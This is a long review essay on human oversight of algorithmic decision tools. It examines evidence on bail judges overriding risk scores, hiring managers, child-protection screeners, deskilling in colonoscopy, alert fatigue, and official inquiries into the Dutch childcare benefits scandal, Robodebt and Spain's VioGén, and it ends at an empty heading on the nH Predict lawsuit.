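A recommendation that repeats what a judge already knows should not change her estimate of the risk. Albright argues that it instead changed the personal consequences of a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the state's recommendation. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which recommendations alter those consequences. But two other motives would produce the same increase. Judges also learned from the law what the legislature wanted, and some may have complied out of respect for the legislature.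 Others may have found it easier to accept the recommendation than to give a reason for rejecting it.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which used data on more than a million Kentucky criminal cases, found that the state's bail reform changed bail decisions significantly but increased releases only slightly. The increase was small partly because some defendants who avoided money bail under the new law would have paid it and gone home anyway. The changes eroded as judges returned to their previous habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

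The erosion is hard to explain by liability, because the law's protection for judges did not change. Judges may have found that this protection helped little once a released defendant had made the news, or they may have returned to old habits. Stevenson measured the whole reform and Albright only one part of it, so both results can be right. Albright's estimate near the cut-off also pools data from the two years after the law, so it may combine a strong early effect with a weaker later one.

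### Whether overrides improve on the tool

Albright's study shows that recommendations influence judges, but it doesn't show whether judges are right to reject them. Angelova and colleagues studied that question using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The judges received a report that scored the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. The tool recommended detaining only defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

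A judge may override the tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. Only overrides of the second kind test her ability to predict. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a version of the tool that released the same share of defendants. If a judge released 80%, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judge had detained some of those people, so the researchers used the rota method to estimate how they would have behaved if released.

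In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, the judges' choices led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the tool's choices would have at the same release rate. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The last figure is much less certain than the first. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The 90% figure has a standard error of 6 points, so even allowing for that error, a large majority of judges do worse than the tool.

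The result was similar when the researchers counted only new arrests, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. These checks matter because the judges might have been pursuing a different aim, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates. The result also held within groups defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, where at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool.

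In the randomised trial in Dane County, by contrast, a judge who often overrode the assessment did better overall than automatic compliance would have. The Dane County researchers compared the judge with the assessment's actual recommendations, which would have led to more needless bail, whereas Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool to match each judge's leniency. A judge who ranks defendants poorly by risk can still make better decisions than a tool that ranks them well but uses a badly chosen cut-off.

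### What the better decision-makers did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool, and luck does not seem to explain it. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for noise.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. No other background characteristic made a significant difference, including experience, political affiliation and a law degree. Both groups treated the facts the tool used, such as prior arrests, in almost the same way.

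The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. The weaker judges were more inclined to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave too little weight to warnings from court officers, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict it. They also overreacted to dramatic events. After a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, and the better judges attached more to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

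The better judges also set different conditions for release. They used money bail about 10 points less often than the other judges, ordered supervision 13 points more often, and imposed conditions related to drugs or alcohol 9 points more often. Supervision and treatment may themselves prevent misconduct, so some of the better judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they set. Training the other judges to predict risk more accurately would not reproduce that part of the advantage.

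These comparisons are less precise than they appear from the 90% and 10% figures. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best ones, so the researchers put a judge in the better group unless there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the tool. Some judges in that group probably did do worse, but the group's decisions overall led to 1.5 points less misconduct than the tool's would have.

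If override rates don't indicate a judge's skill, a court cannot improve decisions simply by disciplining the judges who override most. Override rates were more informative about hiring managers. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the test's recommendation but could hire someone else. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overrode the test more often hired people who left sooner. The opposite would be expected if managers overrode the test because they knew something useful.

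The test itself seems to have helped. An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring*, which used the test's staggered introduction across 131 locations, found that people hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers might accept shorter stays in return for more productive workers, but hourly output data from some of the firms showed little sign that they did.

The selective labels problem applies here too, because nobody knows how long the applicants whom managers passed over would have stayed. Comparing managers avoids this problem only if their workplaces are otherwise alike. At an unpleasant workplace, recommended applicants might turn the job down and those who accept might soon leave, so the manager would appear to make many exceptions and judge applicants poorly. The finding is also an average, so a firm that banned exceptions would lose the good ones along with the bad, and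 the records do not show which exceptions were good.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

An organisation may keep people in charge of decisions mainly to catch a tool's occasional failures. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether people catch them. Since August 2016, the county's child-protection hotline has used a tool that summarises hundreds of facts about a family in a score from 1 to 20. Staff read the score alongside the caller's account and decide whether to send an investigator. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home is 18 or higher, staff need a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

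For some time after the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool treated parts of some families' records as blank and showed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) compared the scores staff saw with those the tool should have shown.

Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, and they were particularly good at investigating cases whose risk it had underestimated. Their decisions had moved closer to its scores since the launch, so they were not simply ignoring it. However, they showed a slight automation bias on reports that required a supervisor's approval to close. This may reflect the procedure as much as trust in the score, because seeking approval takes effort and exposes the worker to blame if the decision turns out badly.

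This result is compatible with the poor record of the bail judges, because the two studies tested different abilities. The hotline staff had to notice when a score did not fit the case in front of them, whereas the judges had to improve on a score that was working properly, which is harder. Hotline staff also had the caller's allegation, which was strong evidence that the tool did not use. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without having spoken to the defendant.

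Many of the errors at the hotline were mild, so the study is weak evidence of how staff would respond to a badly broken tool. The study also measured staff decisions against the corrected score, which is only a prediction. Staff who departed from a wrong score often moved towards what a working tool would have recommended, but that does not prove they made the right decision for the child.

Fogliato and colleagues also found that racial and economic disparities were smaller in the staff's decisions than they would have been if the county had followed the tool automatically. Introducing the tool neither widened nor narrowed existing disparities. But a 2023 study of the same tool, which Haim and Vaithianathan cite, found that it reduced the gap between Black and White children, so its effect on fairness remains unsettled.

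### Unaided skill after working with a tool

Catching a tool's errors requires the skill to do the task without it. Deskilling is the loss of that skill after working with the tool. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

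A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined how well doctors detected adenomas without the help of detection software after they had become used to it. It covered 1,443 unaided colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors, who found an adenoma in 28.4% of those done before their clinics introduced the software and 22.4% of those done afterwards. Patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

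The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed to the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Once the software was available, doctors may also have chosen to work without it in certain kinds of cases. Sánchez calls the result a signal that needs further testing, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary from February 2026, also urges caution.

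A later trial in Norway tested the same concern and found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures in three phases: before they used the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more.

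| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 past procedures) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After the software was removed, the group still showed part of this gain, but the remaining gain disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between the doctors, because those who did most of the procedures in the last phase had generally found more polyps from the start. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any point.

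The fall in the *Lancet* study is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.73, where 1 means no change. In Norway, the 95% range for the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced doctors and 0.79 to 1.34 for the others. A decline as large as the one in the *Lancet* study therefore seems unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is quite possible.

The two studies also measured different things. In the randomised trial of 685 patients, much of the software's benefit came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors stop looking carefully for the smallest growths because the software usually points them out, the Norwegian measure would mostly not detect this change. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the final phase. The Norwegian doctors also knew that they would lose the software, which may have encouraged them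 to keep looking for themselves.

Software might help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with detection software later performed better without it than doctors who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

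These studies make deskilling a reasonable concern but not an established effect. Even the fall in the *Lancet* study may reflect a change in attention more than a loss of ability. A doctor who has come to expect a prompt may scan the screen less actively but could recover within days of losing the software, while a doctor who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like would take longer. To tell these cases apart using detection rates, researchers would need to follow the doctors for long enough to see whether they recover. If a clinic uses the software in every procedure, its records contain no information about unaided skill.

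### Motives that records leave out

Records show that people changed their decisions more clearly than they show why, but elections offer one of the stronger clues. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges were probably responding to public scrutiny, since defendants don't become easier to assess as an election approaches.

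But that scrutiny could lead a judge to follow the tool because it gives her an excuse if something goes wrong, or to become stricter with everyone because she thinks voters want it. Looking at low-risk defendants separately can distinguish the two explanations, because a judge who had become stricter with everyone would also detain more of the people whom the tool recommended releasing.

The hiring records also don't show why a manager passed over a recommended applicant. She may have noticed a real weakness, preferred a friend, or found that the applicant had already taken another job. A firm would want to encourage the first kind of override, stop the second and ignore the third, but it records all three as the same kind of exception.

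Asking people for a written reason helps only if they have an incentive to give the true one. A Kentucky judge who said "flight risk" might have had evidence that the defendant would flee, or might have used the phrase to end the discussion. The court officer on the phone may have had a good idea which it was, but the state's database does not record their conversation.

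## What observation and interviews show about organisational routines

A database may record that a member of staff rejected a score, but a researcher observing her work can also see how she entered the data used to produce it and hear what she told her supervisor about it. Much of the research based on such observation concerns organisational routines, which are the repeated ways people work together on a task, such as hiring someone or deciding which reports of child abuse to investigate.

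### Routines in principle and in practice

In 1958 March and Simon described a routine as a fixed response, learned over time, that spares people from thinking a familiar problem through again. Researchers who later watched people at work found much more variety. In 2003 Feldman and Pentland proposed that every routine has two aspects, as they and their colleagues explain in *What Is Routine Dynamics?* The ostensive aspect is the general idea people have of how the work goes. The performative aspect is what particular people do at a particular time and place. People use the general idea to guide and explain their actions, and the idea comes from what they repeatedly do. They can therefore change a routine gradually just by carrying it out.

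A written procedure is one of the things people use when they carry out a routine, like a form or a screen, rather than the routine itself. Feldman and colleagues cite a 1983 study of filing in triplicate, a task with seven clearly defined steps. Staff had to improvise and then make it look as if they had followed the steps in order. If an organisation tells staff to consider a score and tick a box to confirm that they have, the files may look the same whether staff studied the score or ignored it.

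### Knowledge that a score leaves out

At the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, call screeners take reports, run the risk tool and recommend whether to investigate, and supervisors make the final decision. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county department that runs the hotline, says screeners always have discretion to use the score as part of a wider view of risk. To examine what this meant in practice, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, made two visits within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

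Staff compared the score with what they knew about the family. In one case they described, the data wrongly included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so they overrode the high score. In another, the score was low, but they sent an investigator because the caller had raised concerns about a visiting relative. They also discounted high scores that seemed to come from separated parents repeatedly reporting each other. Since 2018 the tool has used the broad type of allegation, but not these details.

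These accounts help explain how hotline staff could compensate for wrong scores, as the county's records suggest they did. However, people may be more likely to remember overrides that seemed right. Staff also overrode some scores because they were mainly concerned with whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicts events over two years. For example, a teenager with a long history might have a high score even though the only new allegation was truancy.

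The county published documents about the tool but deliberately told its staff little, to discourage them from manipulating the data. Staff developed their own theories of how it worked. They placed informal bets on what a score would be, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Many of their guesses were right, but they believed that adding people to a report raised the score, when a larger number of children lowers it. A screener might therefore override a score because she wrongly thinks a large family has inflated it.

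### Override forms, quotas and sign-off

Investigation is the default for reports with the highest scores, and a supervisor who closes such a report without investigation must justify the decision on a form. The tool's designers intended this extra work to make staff reflect, and staff could also use the form to report possible errors. But staff told Kawakami and colleagues that the form was tedious and that replies to their feedback, when they came, mostly explained why the score was right. Some had stopped giving feedback.

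An analytics team also held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the default. Nobody interviewed knew of an official limit, but several people thought they had sometimes exceeded an unspoken one. Some said they occasionally went along with the tool against their own judgement. This could help explain the slight automation bias in the county's records for reports that needed approval to close. If so, teaching staff about the tool's errors would do little to correct the bias, because they already believed the score was wrong.

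Caseworkers pushed in the opposite direction. They had to carry out the investigations but never saw the score, and they complained about unnecessary ones. Researchers watched one supervisor close a report that had scored 13, partly to avoid burdening caseworkers.

Pretrial officers in Virginia interview defendants in jail, calculate a risk score with a points-based tool, and send the court a recommendation to release or detain. Under state guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of the tool's recommendations, and they must justify each formal override in writing. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across the United States, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and attend hearings.

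Officers could influence the outcome in ways that did not count towards the limit. They could leave the recommendation unchanged but add a note about the defendant's circumstances. When a defendant was close to the cutoff, one officer sometimes edited the entries for employment or drug history to see whether the recommendation would change, and kept the edits if he thought they were legitimate.

Suppose an officer handles 100 defendants and disagrees with the tool about 25 of them, but the quota allows only 15 formal overrides. For the other 10, she can follow the tool, write a note or adjust an entry. The records will show 85% compliance whichever she chooses, so a quota may reduce recorded overrides without reducing the influence of officers' judgement.

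Even officers who followed the rules produced different scores. One said that working 20 hours a week counted as employment, while a colleague in the same office required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. A tool that draws its data automatically from government records leaves less room for such differences, though Allegheny's staff still chose the category of allegation.

Kentucky calculates its scores centrally, without interviewing defendants. But its officers can still influence the judge through the reports they write on defendants' finances and past conduct. Tighter control of one step can therefore move discretion to another.

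Fear of blame also led to overrides. One officer told Riley that he recommended detention for people charged with rape even when the tool recommended release, so that the judge would be responsible if a release went wrong. At another agency, prosecutors had been blaming officers for the tool's recommendations, so the agency added a disclaimer to every report saying that the recommendation was automatic.

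### Time to question an output

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The departments used AI tools to help diagnose lung cancer and breast cancer and to estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the tools' results often conflicted with the radiologists' first judgement and came with no explanation, which made the radiologists less certain.

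Only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer regularly worked through conflicts between the AI's results and their own readings, and included the AI's results in their final judgement. They had developed ways of relating the two, although this took a lot of effort and they were already overstretched. In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much thought.

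The departments had different tools and tasks, so the comparison cannot establish why only one of them developed this habit. Taking an output seriously also does not guarantee a better diagnosis. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists adjusted their estimates in response to predictions and still did no better on average. But the contrast between the departments does show that installing a tool does not create a routine for resolving disagreements with it, so a hospital that wants such a routine has to give its staff time for it.

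Tools can also create work. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports a two-year study of a US child-welfare agency where caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into several algorithms. When the algorithms disrupted their work, caseworkers who were already short of time had to repair the damage. One simple tool led to better outcomes for families, but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly, and that investment may account for part of the improvement. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes similar pressures on criminal courts that use risk tools: high caseloads, limited resources and public scrutiny.

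### Tools that staff ignore

Staff may also ignore a tool. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) describes fieldwork by Angèle Christin, who observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015. She then began studying four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. Newsroom managers had installed software on every computer that showed how many people were reading each article, and encouraged writers to check it. In some newsrooms, writers did not use it, and a few avoided it on principle. Many judges and prosecutors also did not use the risk scores they were given, although their organisations presented themselves as modern and guided by data.

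Christin and Sarah Brayne later linked such resistance to fear of losing skills and of being watched. That explanation fits less well in Pennsylvania, where Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 judges in five counties about a sentencing tool introduced in 2020. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could recall it affecting a decision. Yet most of the judges favoured using data in sentencing, and some were enthusiastic about other risk tools.

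The tool was easy to ignore. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had decided not to show judges the risk score. If a defendant's risk was low or high, the sentencing form displayed only the words "Additional Information", meaning the judge should consider ordering a background report. Several judges did not know where on the form to look, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that the tool existed.

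Judges who did know about it had little reason to change their habits. Each already ordered reports for every trial, only for serious cases, or almost never. In many counties the reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant, and preparing one could take 60 days or more, which some defendants would spend in jail. A judge who expects a report to make no difference to the sentence has good reason not to order one. Algorithm aversion is a poor description of much of this non-use, because many of the judges had never compared the tool's assessments with their own.

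Non-use is common in medicine too. The 34.2% figure that Meyer cites comes from Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, a review of 55 studies involving 3,607 clinicians. Meyer presents it as a share of events, but the average combines the share of events such as alerts, the share of patients, and the share of clinicians who used the system at least once. These measures can differ greatly. If 10 doctors each respond to five of 100 alerts, use is 100% when counted by clinician and 5% by alert.

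Clinicians' true average rate of use could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 47%, and results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor forecast for any one hospital. Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported how often clinicians used the system, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Most of the systems applied clinical guidelines, and rates of use may differ for newer machine-learning tools.

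Kouri and colleagues found higher use of decision support in studies that had formally checked whether the patient data behind the advice were available and of good quality. Use was also higher where researchers had dealt with other obstacles to the recommended treatment, such as the cost of medication. These steps may not have caused the higher use, since better-run projects may be more likely to take them and also get more use for other reasons. But the second finding makes sense, because a doctor has little reason to read advice that her patient cannot afford to follow.

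### Frequent alerts

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention from receiving many alerts that need no response. Dismissing an alert can then become a routine in March and Simon's sense, a fixed response that saves thought. Alert fatigue is a plausible reason why some doctors ignored the first Epic sepsis model. The improved version still raises many false alarms.

A high override rate alone does not prove fatigue. Suppose a nurse receives 100 alerts, five of which need action. She reads them all, acts on the right five and dismisses the other 95. A tired colleague who receives the same alerts acts on the first five and dismisses the rest unread. Both have an override rate of 95%, but the colleague has probably missed most of the patients who needed help. To detect fatigue, a hospital would have to test whether staff become less likely to act on equally serious alerts as the number of alerts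 rises. If staff dismiss the same kinds of alert on quiet days and busy ones, poor alerts are probably causing the overrides.

### What a few sites can establish

Researchers can study only organisations that let them in, and few do. Kawakami and colleagues praise Allegheny County for its unusual openness, so its staff may have had more freedom to criticise the tool than staff elsewhere. Radiologists' behaviour differed across three departments of the same hospital, so a pattern found in one office may not hold in another, even within the same organisation.

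The Pennsylvania findings are easier to generalise. Pruss approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk tools than most, so the others may have used the tool even less. Pruss has also campaigned against this kind of technology, which could have influenced the interpretation of the interviews. But the sentencing commission, which developed the tool, found in its own data that judges ordered background reports no more often than before.

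The judges' explanations for not using the tool are weaker evidence than the fact that they did not use it. Seven of the 15 said their own sentencing was better than other judges', so some may have described their reasons too favourably.

None of these studies followed staff using generative assistants, and not all of their findings will carry over. Assistants that people consult at their own discretion often make no standard recommendation, so there may be no overrides to count or limit. What staff type into them and how much time staff have to check the answers would probably matter more.

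Fieldwork is most useful for finding influences that an experiment would leave out. In a typical experiment, every participant receives the same finished case and the same advice. In Virginia, some defendants never received a score, and pretrial officers suspected this was because jail staff had falsely reported that they declined the interview. A judge might take the missing score as a sign that the defendant had refused to cooperate.

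## What official inquiries and court records show

Parliamentary inquiries and court cases can reveal legal advice, budgets and complaints that researchers observing an office rarely see. Their records often show that somebody warned of the problem early.

### How the Dutch benefits office selected families

The Benefits department of the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and later reclaims anything they were not entitled to. In spring 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed other benefits using fake addresses, and ministers promised more checks before payment. From April 2013 to November 2019, the department used a risk model to choose which childcare and rent allowance applications to check.

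The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, explains how the model worked. Staff proposed indicators, such as income, number of children and the distance between home and nursery. The software weighted them using thousands of past applications that staff had found to be correct or incorrect. Each month, before payments went out, it gave every application a score from 0 to 1 for the risk of an error. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

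New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment during a check. Existing claimants kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) instead reports that the department suspended the benefits of everyone the model selected. The department did stop existing payments to whole groups of parents, but the parliamentary inquiry describes this as part of separate investigations into childcare providers.

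The model was also trained on the results of checks on applications it had selected. This can reinforce a model's mistakes, because the training data then contains few examples of the people it does not select. The department reduced this risk by adding some randomly selected applications. Incorrect training examples were harder to fix. Staff could wrongly reduce an allowance if a parent did not send the requested documents or the department failed to record them properly, and that application may then have been used to train the model as a genuine error.

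### What staff knew about a flagged file

The staff who checked the files knew neither the score nor the reason for selection. This secrecy is defensible, because staff who don't see the score have to judge the file for themselves. If they saw a score of 0.95, they might keep looking until they found a fault. But staff who receive only selected files still know that each one looked suspicious to somebody.

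The checkers also could not dismiss a bad reason for selecting a family, because they did not know what the reason was. Suppose the model picked a family mainly because the nursery was 12 kilometres from home. A checker who knew this could ask about it, learn that the mother worked next door to the nursery, and close the file. Without the reason, the checker would have to examine everything, and might find an unrelated missing signature. When the department began testing a replacement on 500 rent allowance applications in 2021, it told staff why each application had been selected, and staff told the applicant.

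One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The department included it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because staff had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. As the model received more correct applications from this group, the indicator lost influence, and the department removed it from the childcare model in October 2018.

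In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that using the indicator had been unlawful and discriminatory. It also condemned the department for processing data on second nationalities, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). These findings are separate, because in the risk model a person with Dutch and another nationality scored the same as a person with only Dutch nationality. The authority's chairman said the tax authority had misled his investigators "several times". The authority's *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines totalling €2.75 million in November 2021.

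The model could still burden some groups more than others after nationality was removed. Single parents, city residents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 childcare applications with the highest scores. The ministry attributes part of this to poorer families receiving larger allowances, but accepts that bias may also have played a role. The department had regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield, but did not properly examine which groups it was selecting until late 2019. It could have compiled a list of the highest-scoring applications in any month since 2013.

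### The rule that turned errors into debts

A check would have done much less damage if small errors had led to small corrections. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry, describes an "all or nothing" approach in which the department could reclaim the whole year's allowance if a parent had failed to pay part of her share of the childcare costs or had left out a signature.

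Suppose a parent received €12,000, spent all of it on childcare and paid €200 too little of her own share. A proportionate correction might have been about €200. Under the department's approach she owed €12,000, or €500 a month over the standard 24 months. The department refused personal repayment plans to parents it suspected of malice or gross negligence. Officials reported in 2019 that it had rejected around two-thirds of requests on these grounds. A common reason was that the parent had reported late that childcare had stopped.

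The department also had a financial reason to find errors. In 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recoup this sum every year by reducing the number of benefits awarded incorrectly. Its directors ran the organisation on this basis until 2019. Only checks that found errors contributed to the target, but the inquiry did not measure how much this affected individual decisions.

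Many parents came under suspicion without the model's involvement. When the department suspected a childcare provider of fraud, it checked all the parents who used that provider. Managers spoke of an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80% of the parents were in the wrong and 20% were not, but they had no data to support these figures. The inquiry examined these group investigations and the repayment rule. Parliament had excluded risk profiles that used nationality from the inquiry's remit, so the report is weak evidence of how much harm the model caused.

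The same kind of model selected files for both the rent allowance and the childcare allowance, so the two can be roughly compared. The scandal centred on the childcare allowance, which had more conditions that claimants could get wrong and a much harsher penalty for mistakes. This suggests that replacing the model would not have been enough.

### Warnings in the Netherlands

The records contain warnings about the repayment rule, the group investigations and the nationality indicator. Some came before the model existed.

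| Date | Warning | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The State Advocate, the government's lawyer, advised that partial allowances were possible and each case should be judged individually | Benefits department | Chose the strict rule, which he had called "arguable" |
| 2013 | The deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator | Benefits department | Kept the indicator for five more years |
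| Late 2014 | Tax officials reported that the strict rule could cause parents serious financial problems | The junior finance minister, Eric Wiebes | Supported a change, then let the matter drop |
| 2015 | Senior tax officials noted the effect of group checks on innocent parents | The same officials, who planned to involve politicians | The item disappeared from their action list |
| March 2017 | A technical coordinator described the department's errors and argued for compensation | Benefits management team | Did not tell Wiebes |
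| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families | Ministers and parliament | Treated the case as isolated until 2019 |

The deputy ombudsman's warning looks stronger in hindsight than it was. After hearing the department's explanation, he concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory by design but could discriminate in practice. Statistics on whom the model selected would have helped to show whether they did.

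Divided responsibility explains much of the inaction. The Ministry of Social Affairs set childcare policy, while the tax administration, part of the Ministry of Finance, paid and reclaimed the money, so each ministry could regard the problem as partly the other's. In 2014 the tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, but officials at Social Affairs did not favour a change. Wiebes had been willing to raise it with Lodewijk Asscher, the minister of Social Affairs, but gave it no further thought, and his officials did not remind him.

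The courts made this easier. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the strict rule for years, and officials then told ministers that they had no legal alternative. The Council changed its position in October 2019, and proportionate repayments began that December. A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), examined how the affair could have happened. It partly blamed tougher fraud laws, as well as cuts and digitisation that left people with less help completing forms, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

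### Robodebt and a simple average

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused similar harm without machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the government looked for overpaid benefits by spreading people's annual income from tax records evenly over the year, even though entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight.

For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have hidden income and to owe money. The government then expected people like her to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were several years old.

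In 2023, a royal commission found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way was inconsistent with the law. Senior officials there and in the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, could have stopped the scheme or asked for new legislation. The proposal to cabinet did not disclose the problem. In both countries, the state treated a sign of a possible error as grounds for a debt, and required people with little money to prove the debt was wrong. A more accurate model would have produced fewer false debts in Australia, but the rest would have been just as hard to contest.

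### Spain's VioGén and the 95% figure

Officials can also do too little because of a low score. Since 2007 Spanish police have used VioGén, an Interior Ministry system, to estimate the risk that a woman who reports a violent partner will be attacked again. An officer answers questions about the case, and the software calculates a risk level that determines what protection the police offer.

AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* quotes Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, calling it a "simple algorithm". The algorithm gives more weight to factors that research has linked more closely to repeat violence, but López Ossorio would not disclose the exact formula. Officers could raise the computed risk level if they thought the woman was in greater danger, but a 2014 study found that they kept it in 95% of cases.

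This figure doesn't prove that the police defer to the software, though it is often taken as proof. Like a nurse's rate of dismissed alerts, it doesn't show whether people departed from the software in the right cases. If VioGén rated the risk too low for 5% of women, officers who raised the level for exactly those women would also have kept the computed level 95% of the time. The 2014 study gave the ministry good reason to find out whether officers were deferring to the software. It could have asked a random group of officers to record their own estimates before seeing the computed level.

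A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, describes a case in which a VioGén risk rating proved wrong. Lobna Hemid told police in Madrid that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions, and VioGén rated Hemid's risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her weeks later. An officer in this position could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although the ministry designed the questions and decided what protection a low rating would bring.

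The same news report cites a judicial review of 98 killings in which VioGén had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. That is alarming, but the ratings could still have helped identify women at higher risk. If 85% of all the women assessed were in those two categories, the other 15% would account for 44% of the deaths, so their risk of being killed would be between four and five times as high. Even then, police would be giving the least protection to more than half of the women who died.

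Outsiders have had difficulty finding out more. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, published an audit in 2022 without access to the ministry's own data, relying instead on sources such as interviews with women who had reported abuse. It criticised the weak human oversight and the lack of independent evaluation. Interviews can show that questions are confusing or officers are rushed, but not how often VioGén's ratings are wrong.

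In January 2025 the ministry introduced VioGén 2, which abolished the lowest risk category, so every woman with an active case is now rated at least low. The change is a sensible response to the deaths of women whom the old version had placed in the lowest category. However, AlgorithmWatch described the measures for the lowest scores as occasional discreet checks, and moving women up a category changes little if officers have no time to make more of them. Removing the category also does not affect how often officers question the software.

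### What the nH Predict lawsuit alleges

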